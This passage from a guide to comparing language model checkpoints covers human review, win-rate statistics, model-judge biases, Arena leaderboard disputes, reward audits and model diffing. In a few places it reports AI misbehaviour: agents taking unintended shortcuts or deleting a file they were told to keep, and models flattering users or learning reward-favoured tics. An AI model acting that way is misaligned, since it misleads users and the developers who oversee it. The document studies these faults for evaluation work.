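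The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Success rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

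A run of good answers may make readers less alert. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task where the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 cases when they completed a faultless task in between. The groups were small, but the pattern is worrying for anyone reading a long series of mostly good samples.

Physicians did no better in a simulation summarised in Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of them failed to deal adequately with each error, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught harmful omissions about as often as false statements.

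Readers also object to correct answers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted, but also objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, someone who reads 1,000 answers, 20 of them faulty, will flag about nine of the faulty ones and 98 of the good ones. More than nine in ten of those flags will be mistaken, and the reader will report a fault rate of nearly 11% instead of the true 2%. Rechecking every flagged answer can remove the mistaken flags, but it won't find the 11 faulty answers that the reader missed.

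Readers who miss errors also have to read more answers to find a rare fault. If a fault occurs in 1% of answers, a perfect reader needs to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of noticing it, while a reader who recognises only 40% of the faulty answers needs about 750. A reader who can't recognise that kind of fault at all won't notice it, however many answers they read.

Most of these experiments used planted errors that people had to check facts or code to find. Looking at outputs can reveal faults that are obvious to any user, even when automated tests miss them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working system of AI agents with 4,286 automated tests, which kept passing during most of the failures that went unnoticed. The most productive way to find such failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would, so the developers set aside 30 minutes a week to do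 this. This is one team's account of its own system, but it agrees with Hugging Face's experience with SmolLM3, where talking to the model exposed a fault that the benchmarks had missed.

Readers may also do better with help. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges marked mathematical proofs written by language models. After several hundred proofs, they began to receive a machine-written summary of each proof and its possible problems. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors, but this is their own impression, and such summaries could also steer readers towards the problems they list.

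### Transcripts that nobody can read in full

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching files, running code and reading the results. The transcript of one attempt can be hundreds of steps long. At ten seconds a step, a 300-step transcript takes 50 minutes to read, and 100 of them take 83 hours. A developer comparing several checkpoints would have to repeat this for each one.

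*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. It also suggests choosing transcripts of different lengths and looking closely at successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found an unintended shortcut.

A reader who skips part of a transcript can miss serious mistakes. Someone who reads the first 20 and last 20 steps of a 300-step transcript sees 13% of it. If the agent makes one serious mistake, equally likely to be at any step, the reader will miss it 87% of the time. Readers can recognize some mistakes only if they know what happened earlier. For example, deleting a file at step 140 looks harmless unless the reader remembers an instruction at step 3 to leave that file alone.

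Developers can have another language model read the transcripts, but *Transect* (2026) warns that this gives researchers a lot of freedom in their analysis. They choose the reading model, the wording of its instructions and which attempts to include. Someone who tries five wordings and reports only the one that finds the expected pattern has hand-picked the evidence, even if the model read every step. The *Transect* software links its reports to the original transcripts, which helps people check each finding and catch false alarms, but the links don't help them find faults that the reading model missed.

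## How are two checkpoints compared side by side?

Developers usually measure a win rate by paired comparison, in which a person or a model judge chooses between two checkpoints' answers to each prompt. Public websites now collect such votes from anyone. The method is simple, but small differences in win rate are often due to chance, and every kind of judge has biases that can favour one checkpoint for the wrong reason.

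### Setting up the comparison

As in a careful spot check, both checkpoints answer the same prompts under the same settings, and the judge sees the answers unlabelled and in random order. The judge then chooses one answer or declares a tie. People need the tie option because two checkpoints from one run often write nearly identical answers, and anyone forced to choose between those is guessing. A tie usually counts as half a win:

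win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of prompts

Giving both checkpoints the same prompts lets a reader detect smaller differences between them. Suppose someone rates a customer-service assistant's answers from 1 to 10. Answers to "Where is my parcel?" get 8 or 9, and answers about refunds for discounted gifts get 3 or 4. If the checkpoints answered different prompts, a few extra gift questions for the better one could hide a real improvement of half a point. When both answer the same prompts, the difficulty affects both ratings and largely cancels out of the difference. Comparing the two answers directly also means the reader doesn't have to apply a rating scale consistently throughout the day.

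Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the gain from pairing as a formula:

variance of the average difference = (variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores − 2 × covariance) / n

The covariance is larger when the two checkpoints score high on the same prompts and low on the same prompts. In one of Miller's examples, the two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing then reduces the variance by a third, and 969 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 percentage points. Without pairing, each model would need about 1,450 questions.

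That example leaves out the randomness of sampling. If each model gives one sampled answer per question, graded right or wrong, the comparison needs about 3,900 questions under Miller's assumptions. Averaging the scores of ten answers per question reduces this to about 1,260.

Lowering the temperature takes less compute than drawing more samples, but Miller advises against using it to reduce this noise unless users will get the lower temperature too. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Greedy decoding moves every chance above 50% to 100% and every chance below 50% to 0. This triples the variance between questions, which extra samples can't reduce, from 1/12 to 1/4.

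A win rate measures how often the judge prefers one checkpoint's answers to the other's, not whether either checkpoint's answers are acceptable. A new checkpoint could win 70% of comparisons because it is more polite, even though both checkpoints invent refund rules. Also asking the judge, for example, whether the better answer is good enough to send would reveal this problem. The win rate also doesn't show the reasons for each choice, which readers' notes or an automatic description of the differences can provide.

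### How many comparisons are enough

If a checkpoint wins a share p of n comparisons with no ties, the standard error of its win rate is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 55 wins in 100, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the 95% range for the win rate runs from about 45% to 65%. The result is consistent with a clear improvement, no difference or a slight decline. The table shows how many prompts give an 80% chance of detecting various true win rates at the usual 5% false-alarm threshold.

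| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |

A 70% win rate is easy to detect by hand. But neighbouring checkpoints from the same run rarely differ that much, and few developers will pay people to compare 780 pairs for each decision.

Ties affect the precision of the win rate. A checkpoint with 30 wins, 50 ties and 20 losses also has a win rate of 55%, but its 95% range is narrower, about 48% to 62%, because each tie counts as half a win, which is close to the average. If the developer drops the ties, the win rate becomes 30 out of 50, or 60%, with a range from 46% to 74%. Both figures are legitimate, but "wins 60% of the time" sounds like a bigger improvement if the developer doesn't mention that half the comparisons were ties.

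Paired intervals can also show that two scores don't really conflict. Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a maths benchmark but trails by 3.1 on programming and 2.7 on multilingual maths. Only the maths lead is clear, because its 95% interval, 1.2 to 3.8 points, excludes zero. The other two intervals include zero, running from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead on programming and from 6.1 behind to 0.7 ahead on multilingual maths.

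These calculations assume that prompts are independent. Questions about the same document are not, just as several answers to one prompt aren't. Miller measured the effect on benchmarks with models from Anthropic. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats 250 maths problems in different languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. A developer who ignored the grouping on DROP would report an interval only a third as wide as it should be. The calculation should therefore treat each document or conversation, with all its questions, as one unit.

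### Model judges and their biases

A model judge can compare thousands of pairs in an afternoon, which solves the problem of small samples, but the comparisons can still be biased.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results, which cancels the advantage of position. If a judge gives checkpoint A a 90% chance of being better when A's answer comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%. If the judge always picks the first answer, the average is 50%, which is a tie and doesn't show which checkpoint is better.

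*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older judges on triples of models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, answer order changed the winner of at least one comparison on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias, while letting it declare ties increased it. The tie option that helps human readers may harm a model judge's verdicts, so a developer should test it before relying on it.

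Judges also tend to favour longer answers. Length control corrects for this by fitting a statistical model that includes the effect of length difference on the judge's choice, then recalculating the win rate with that effect set to zero. For example, a raw win rate of 65% is 0.62 in log-odds, the scale such models use. If length accounts for 0.40 of that, the remaining 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of about 55%.

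Xu and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 20 models with a ranking from human votes on the public website Chatbot Arena. Length control raised the rank correlation from 81.4% to 95.0%. This is good evidence that length had distorted the raw ranking. But the human ranking had also been adjusted for style, so part of the improvement may come from applying similar corrections to both. Length control can also take away credit that an answer deserves, for example when the new checkpoint's answers are longer because they include the refund deadline.

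Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, or writing that resembles it. Developers often fine-tune on answers from a strong model and then use the same model as the judge, so a checkpoint may win because it has learned to sound like the judge. Swapping the order of the two answers doesn't help, because each answer keeps its style in either position. A judge from another developer is safer, although it will have its own preferences. Comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of the pairs shows whether those preferences affect the choice of checkpoint.

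### When a judge agrees overall but picks the wrong answer

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted scores over a large set of answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why this can mislead. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, without seeing the answers side by side. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

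The difference arises because some prompts get better answers than others, whoever writes them. A judge that gives high scores to all four answers on an easy prompt and low scores to all four on a hard one will agree with the reference overall, even if it can't pick the best of the four. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's.

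Landesberg then used the judge's scores to select one answer per prompt. This achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It did not do better partly because it used only about 20 different scores, which left 67% of pairs tied.

Landesberg also tested direct comparison, showing the judge both answers to a prompt together. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. These pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised both figures. Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test, where the judge compared all six pairs among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement with direct comparison and 26.2% with separate scoring.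 For GPT-5, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts. The figures also clearly depend on the set-up, since both GPT-5 results were far above its 21% in the main test.

Other judges varied widely on a shared sample of about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
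| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The best judge did far better than the worst, and newer models may do even better. But the reference scores are stored estimates of quality, not fresh human votes, so the table is only indirect evidence of how often these judges agree with people.

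Choosing one answer to one prompt is also harder than choosing between two checkpoints over many prompts, and Landesberg accepts that overall measures can be suitable for ranking whole models. Random errors by the judge shrink the measured difference without reversing it. Suppose people prefer the new checkpoint on 60% of prompts, and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time, whichever checkpoint they prefer. The judge will then prefer the new checkpoint on 54% of prompts (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Detecting this preference takes about 1,200 prompts with the judge, compared with 190 with people, but judging 1,200 prompts is affordable with a model.

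A judge still has to be tested on the kind of comparison it will make. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main data, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. Checkpoints from one run are similar, so a judge's success at telling strong models from weak ones is little evidence that it can tell step 400 from step 500.

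Landesberg didn't train any model against these judges, and presents the connection with reinforcement learning as an analogy. If a reward model is as weak as these judges at ranking answers to the same prompt, the training signal would be noisier and the model being trained might improve more slowly. The study doesn't measure that effect, or what happens when a model changes its answers to suit the judge.

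### Ranking a whole series of checkpoints

Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs. Comparing every pair on 200 prompts in both orders takes 18,000 judgements, so many developers compare each checkpoint only with one fixed baseline, such as the last checkpoint. That takes 3,600 judgements, but it assumes that the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking.

The assumption fails if preferences form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can happen on a single prompt when a judge decides each pair on different grounds, such as preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone and C to A for brevity. Xu and colleagues found cycles or similar contradictions on 4% to 8% of prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and on 21% to 23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Picking each winner at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to guessing. With GPT-4-Turbo, contradictions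 were most common when all three models were about equally good, as neighbouring checkpoints usually are.

Cycles can also arise in win rates when the judge is perfectly consistent on every prompt. Consider three checkpoints and three prompts:

| Prompt | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | A | B | C |
| Complaint | B | C | A |
| Delivery | C | A | B |

Suppose checkpoint A beats B on two prompts out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. This can happen without any judging errors, because the checkpoints are good at different things. No overall ranking is consistent with all three results.

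Full cycles, where model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, were rare in Xu's experiments. None appeared among the 20 models when the researchers averaged the results from both orders of presenting the answers. Milder inconsistencies still changed the rankings. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should have won 68% too, but it won 72%. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever model served as the baseline.

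To keep any single opponent from determining the ranking, Xu and colleagues compared every pair of language models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula that links reward scores to human choices. It gives the language models the strengths that best fit all the comparisons together. With length control, this modestly raised the rank correlation with human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also designed a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model mainly against opponents of similar strength, and it performs almost as well.

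Changing the judge's instructions helped less. Adding a checklist reduced cycles slightly, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased them. *ELSPR* (2025) instead proposes removing contradictory preferences from the data used to train judges.

A Bradley–Terry ranking always puts the checkpoints in order, even when the evidence for that order is weak. If the leading candidates beat one another in a cycle, or their confidence intervals overlap, a developer can reasonably treat them as tied and choose between them on other grounds. The winner of a long series needs a fresh test, because selection bias usually inflates its score.

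### Live tests with users

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the new checkpoint and others the old one, then compares how the two groups behave. Users with the new checkpoint might give more thumbs-up ratings, ask fewer follow-up questions or return more often the next week. The test covers the questions and whole conversations of actual users, which a fixed set of prompts can only imitate.

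Most users see only one version, so the comparison loses the benefit of pairing. It also relies on feedback that few users give. If 4.0% of the old checkpoint's answers get a thumbs-up and the new one's true rate is 4.4%, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement requires about 39,000 answers from each version, including unrated ones, and more if many come from the same users. A large company can collect that many in a day, but a small one may never do so.

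A bigger problem is that a thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time. A person who gets confident but wrong tax advice may like it until they discover the error months later. An answer can also win immediate approval by praising the user or agreeing with them. OpenAI's live test of the GPT-4o update looked favourable, but the company later withdrew the update for excessive flattery. Later outcomes, such as whether a customer had to ask again about the same refund, take longer to measure but are harder to improve by flattery.

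### Public arenas

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, runs paired comparisons in public. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports each model's strength as a score. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead to only about 51.4%.

An arena gives a developer new prompts every day and judges who have no stake in the result, but these voters have biases too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that when a comparison was inserted into an existing conversation, voters favoured the answer on the left and answers from the organisation whose model had written the earlier replies. In May 2026 Arena added terms to its statistical model to correct for both biases, much as length control corrects for length bias in model judges.

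Small differences at the top of the table mean little. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would rarely have this effect. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and the result mainly shows that they were nearly tied.

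Arena visitors vote for whatever they like in a short reading, and a developer can train a model to win those votes. In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted in Willison (2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version for comparison.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the wider objection that Arena let companies test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. The paper acknowledges that some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

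*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports two tests of what multiple entries could gain. The same checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, submitted twice, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between the copies. Two different candidates for Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the advantage of testing many variants, but its results are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

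LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on a spread of quality the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The identical copies' scores had overlapping intervals, so their difference was ordinary noise. LMArena estimated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, an advantage that disappears as new votes arrive. It also said that any provider could test several variants, under a policy public since March 2024.

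The organisers are right that overlapping scores for two identical checkpoints don't show a fault in the voting. But noise in the scores lets a company get a higher score by testing many entries and picking the best. The copies' scores were uncertain by about 20 points either way. If a company tested 27 identical variants with that much uncertainty, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. More votes reduce this advantage, which is why Arena's figure for 3,000 votes is lower.

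The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several variants privately. If a company then releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. The new votes correct for luck because they played no part in the selection, but they don't correct for a real difference in appeal. If one of 27 variants wins because it flatters visitors more than the others, it will keep winning with new voters.

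Access to arena data raises a similar problem. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its gains on other tasks were limited. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. It still shows that a checkpoint can improve greatly on one kind of comparison without improving much on other tasks.

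Votes are also a poor way to judge long tasks that a visitor can't check. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, therefore ranks models partly by what users do, such as whether they download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again.

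## How can an impression from reading be turned into a measurement?

A remark such as "the new checkpoint sounds too familiar" may be right, but nobody can check it, and it doesn't show how much has changed. Turning it into a measurement takes four steps:

1. Write down the impression and copy out the words that caused it.
2. Define it so that two readers agree on which answers it applies to.
3. Count it in both checkpoints' answers to fresh prompts.
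4. Test whether the reward favours it.

The count shows whether the impression was right, and the reward test can show why training produced the habit. OpenAI used a similar method when it traced its models' increasing use of the word "goblin" to one of its rewards. Researchers have also automated parts of the process.

### Agreeing on a definition

"Too familiar" could mean pet names, jokes or unwanted sympathy, so two readers may flag different answers. "Opens by praising the customer's question" is narrower, and a reader can point to the sentence. To test a definition, two people label the same answers separately and calculate Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by luck:

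kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each flag 10 answers out of 100, and 6 of those answers are flagged by both. The readers agree on 92 answers, the 6 that both flagged and the 86 that neither did. But two people who each flagged 10 answers at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. If the readers had only 3 flags in common, they would still agree on 86 answers, but kappa would be 0.22.

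Two people can agree on the wording of a criterion and mean different things by it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got a program that searched for the symbol, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's. More grading couldn't fix the mismatch, because every candidate program was based on the same misreading of the criterion.

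The practitioners preferred to check counts, formats and fixed phrases with programs, and to use model judges for qualities that are harder to define. A program applies its rule the same way to both checkpoints, so it is the better choice whenever the quality is defined precisely enough to code.

### Counting on fresh prompts

A reader can't confirm an impression with the same answers that prompted it. The reader noticed the habit partly because it happened to be common in those answers, so counting it there overstates how often the model shows it, just as selection bias inflates the score of the best checkpoint.

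Suppose both checkpoints answer the same 500 fresh prompts. The new one praises the question in 50 answers (10%) and the old one in 25 (5%), with 10 prompts where both do. That leaves 40 prompts where only the new checkpoint does it and 15 where only the old one does, so the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 8 percentage points. The impression that the fault had become more common was right, although 90% of the new answers don't have it.

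Word counts also depend on length. If answers double in length, the share containing a given rare word can nearly double without any change in style. Reporting the rate per 1,000 words as well as per answer shows whether this has happened.

### Testing whether the reward favours it

The quickest test uses the training log. For each prompt where some sampled answers have the feature and others don't, the developer compares the average rewards of the two groups. A difference shows that the feature and the reward are correlated, but the feature may not be the cause. For example, answers that praise the question may also be longer or more detailed, which could explain their higher rewards.

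Editing an answer and scoring it again gives stronger evidence. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs added "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France, and the reward model's score rose. Conceding that the user was right and the assistant wrong also raised scores, while "I don't know" lowered them. These tests used short prompts and one fairly weak reward model, so other reward models may not share these quirks. Riggs found them by analysing the model's internal activity, but a reader of the post pointed out that AI companies already commonly use a simpler method, which involves looking at high-scoring answers, guessing what they share, adding it to an answer and checking whether the score rises.

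An edit meant to change one feature of an answer can change others too. A model told to add jargon might also tidy the grammar, and that could affect the reward model's score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by having a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of rewriting applied to both.

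One study tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness on four reward models and three model judges, with 100 questions per feature. Three people also judged each pair, because rewarding a feature that people want isn't a fault. Models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The model judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs and people chose it in about 50%, so a developer who suspects flattery shouldn't rely on an untested model judge to confirm it.

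Plausible guesses about a reward model often fail when tested. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, asked GPT-4o to explain why one answer scored higher than another, then tested each explanation in both directions. Adding the behaviour named in the explanation to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. The researchers then trained smaller models on the test results, and 38% to 48% of those models' explanations passed. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting of the answers, but sounding right is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

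If the reward does favour a feature, the preference data may be the cause. In a sample of the training data for Bharadwaj's reward models, when only one of two answers used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) extracted such features automatically, without specifying them in advance, and found that a small number explained most of the preferences in seven datasets. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model designed to let developers trace each score to a few readable features.

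### The creature words at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. The check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

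The result is more convincing because the researcher named the words before anyone counted them, instead of searching thousands of words for the largest increase. But the count came from ordinary use rather than a fixed set of prompts, so part of the rise could reflect a change in what users asked. The count also measured something narrower than the complaint, since a model can be overfamiliar without mentioning goblins.

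OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and a new analysis found the words concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT offered whose system message included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

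The company then audited the rewards by using its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

That reward explained the habit in Nerdy responses but not elsewhere, because training had applied it only when the Nerdy system message was present. OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the message. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and the company concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the others. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit further, and OpenAI found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. In the same search, it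 also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, which shows why it helps to read a sample of whatever a program counts.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it used creature words even more than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI told Codex in its instructions not to use them.

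The written account omits the absolute rates, the number of datasets in the audit, and how much higher the scores were, all of which a reader would need to judge the size of the problem. A 175% rise could mean going from 4 to 11 responses in every 100,000, which few users would notice, or from 4 to 11 in every 100. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 showing the preference. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. The preference is therefore probably real even with only 21 datasets, but its size can't be determined without the score differences.

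The evidence that the habit spread is also indirect, because something else in training could have raised both rates together. The clearest test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and count again, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. OpenAI's explanation is still the most likely one, since the habit was concentrated in one setting, the reward favored it, and both rates rose together.

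### VibeCheck

The goblin investigation depended on somebody noticing the right word. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses language models to look for differences between answers. It defines a "vibe" as an axis along which two answers can differ, such as formal to friendly.

The method starts with a random sample of prompts, each with an answer from both models. GPT-4o reads these in batches of five and proposes axes, describing the low and high end of each. It then condenses the proposals into a list of the most common.

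Two cheaper model judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, next score a larger set of answer pairs on each axis. A pair gets 1 if model A's answer is higher, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are similar or the axis doesn't apply. Each judge scores every pair in both orders, and its score is 0 if swapping the order changes its verdict. The method averages the two judges' scores and rounds the result.

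Dunlap and colleagues then measure three properties:

- *Agreement.* They drop an axis if the kappa between the two judges is below 0.2.
- *Separation.* They average the scores over all pairs and drop an axis if the result is below 0.05 in size. If model A is friendlier on 400 prompts out of 1,000, less friendly on 350 and similar on 250, the average is exactly 0.05.
- *Preference.* They fit a statistical model that predicts from the axis scores which answer people preferred, and test it on new pairs.

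The thresholds for agreement and separation are low, and the method doesn't drop an axis for failing to predict preferences. Finally, GPT-4o proposes new axes to cover the pairs where the existing ones failed to identify which model wrote which answer. After three to five rounds, further axes add little.

The researchers applied this to Chatbot Arena votes between Llama-3-70B and two rivals, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was as popular with voters as its rivals, although it did worse on standard benchmarks. Its answers scored as funnier, more heavily formatted, fuller of examples and less inclined to comment on ethics, and answers with these traits tended to win votes. Scores on ten axes identified which model wrote an answer 80% of the time and predicted the voter's choice 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A ready-made list of ten common axes identified the model 72% of the time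 but predicted votes equally well. Searching for new axes therefore helped describe how the models differed, but did not help explain what people liked.

The preferences also depended on the task. Responses with humour and expressive emotion won more often on writing prompts and less often on science and technical ones. A developer who measured the effect of humour across all prompts together could therefore find almost no effect.

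VibeCheck can miss differences that its models fail to detect. In an earlier study, 200 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and reported ten main differences. VibeCheck found most of them, but not that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts, or that it answered questions literally where people inferred what was meant. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o has trouble detecting weaknesses typical of GPT models. Readers overlook confident errors too, so neither reading nor VibeCheck replaces checking the facts.

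The judges matter as much as the model that proposes the axes. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that the cheap judges are often wrong and that repeated runs can produce different axes. Two judges can also agree because they share a misunderstanding. Where no human votes existed, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the preferences. On maths problems that GPT-4o and Llama-405B had both solved, these judges preferred GPT-4o's answers 76% of the time, which Dunlap and colleagues linked to Llama's long explanations. GPT-4o was partly judging its own work, so the link may reflect the judges' preferences more than those of human readers.

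### Newer tools for comparing versions

Researchers now call the automatic search for differences between models "model diffing". *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing it and tested the results on prompts the search hadn't used.

In the first method, both models answer 1,000 prompts taken from real conversations. A language model lists the differences within each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a claim, such as "model A uses more tables". The second method, adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), runs both sets of answers through a third model and finds which of that model's internal features are active more often for one set than for the other.

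A model judge then checked each claim on 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues report two numbers for every claim. Frequency is the share of prompts where the two models differ in the way claimed, in either direction, and accuracy is the share of those prompts where the difference is in the claimed direction. One claim was that a fine-tuned model invented facts more than its original did. It had a frequency of 26.5% and an accuracy of 72%, which means the fine-tuned model was worse on about 95 of the 500 prompts and the original was worse on about 37. A single combined score would not distinguish a rare but perfectly reliable sign from a common but weak one.

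The most useful test for choosing between versions compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer preview used more tables and headings, while the stable version was more conversational. A simple text search confirmed the difference in tables, finding them in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. These differences don't show which version is better, but a developer could use them to decide whether the changes were intended.

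Another test compared a Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, which appeared on only 3.4% of prompts. Only the method based on written descriptions showed that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods missed the main change in a model trained to assume that the user is a woman, though they found real side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts, few of which gave it an opportunity to do so. Scoring the claims also can't reveal differences that the search missed, so a short list of differences doesn't prove that two checkpoints are otherwise alike.

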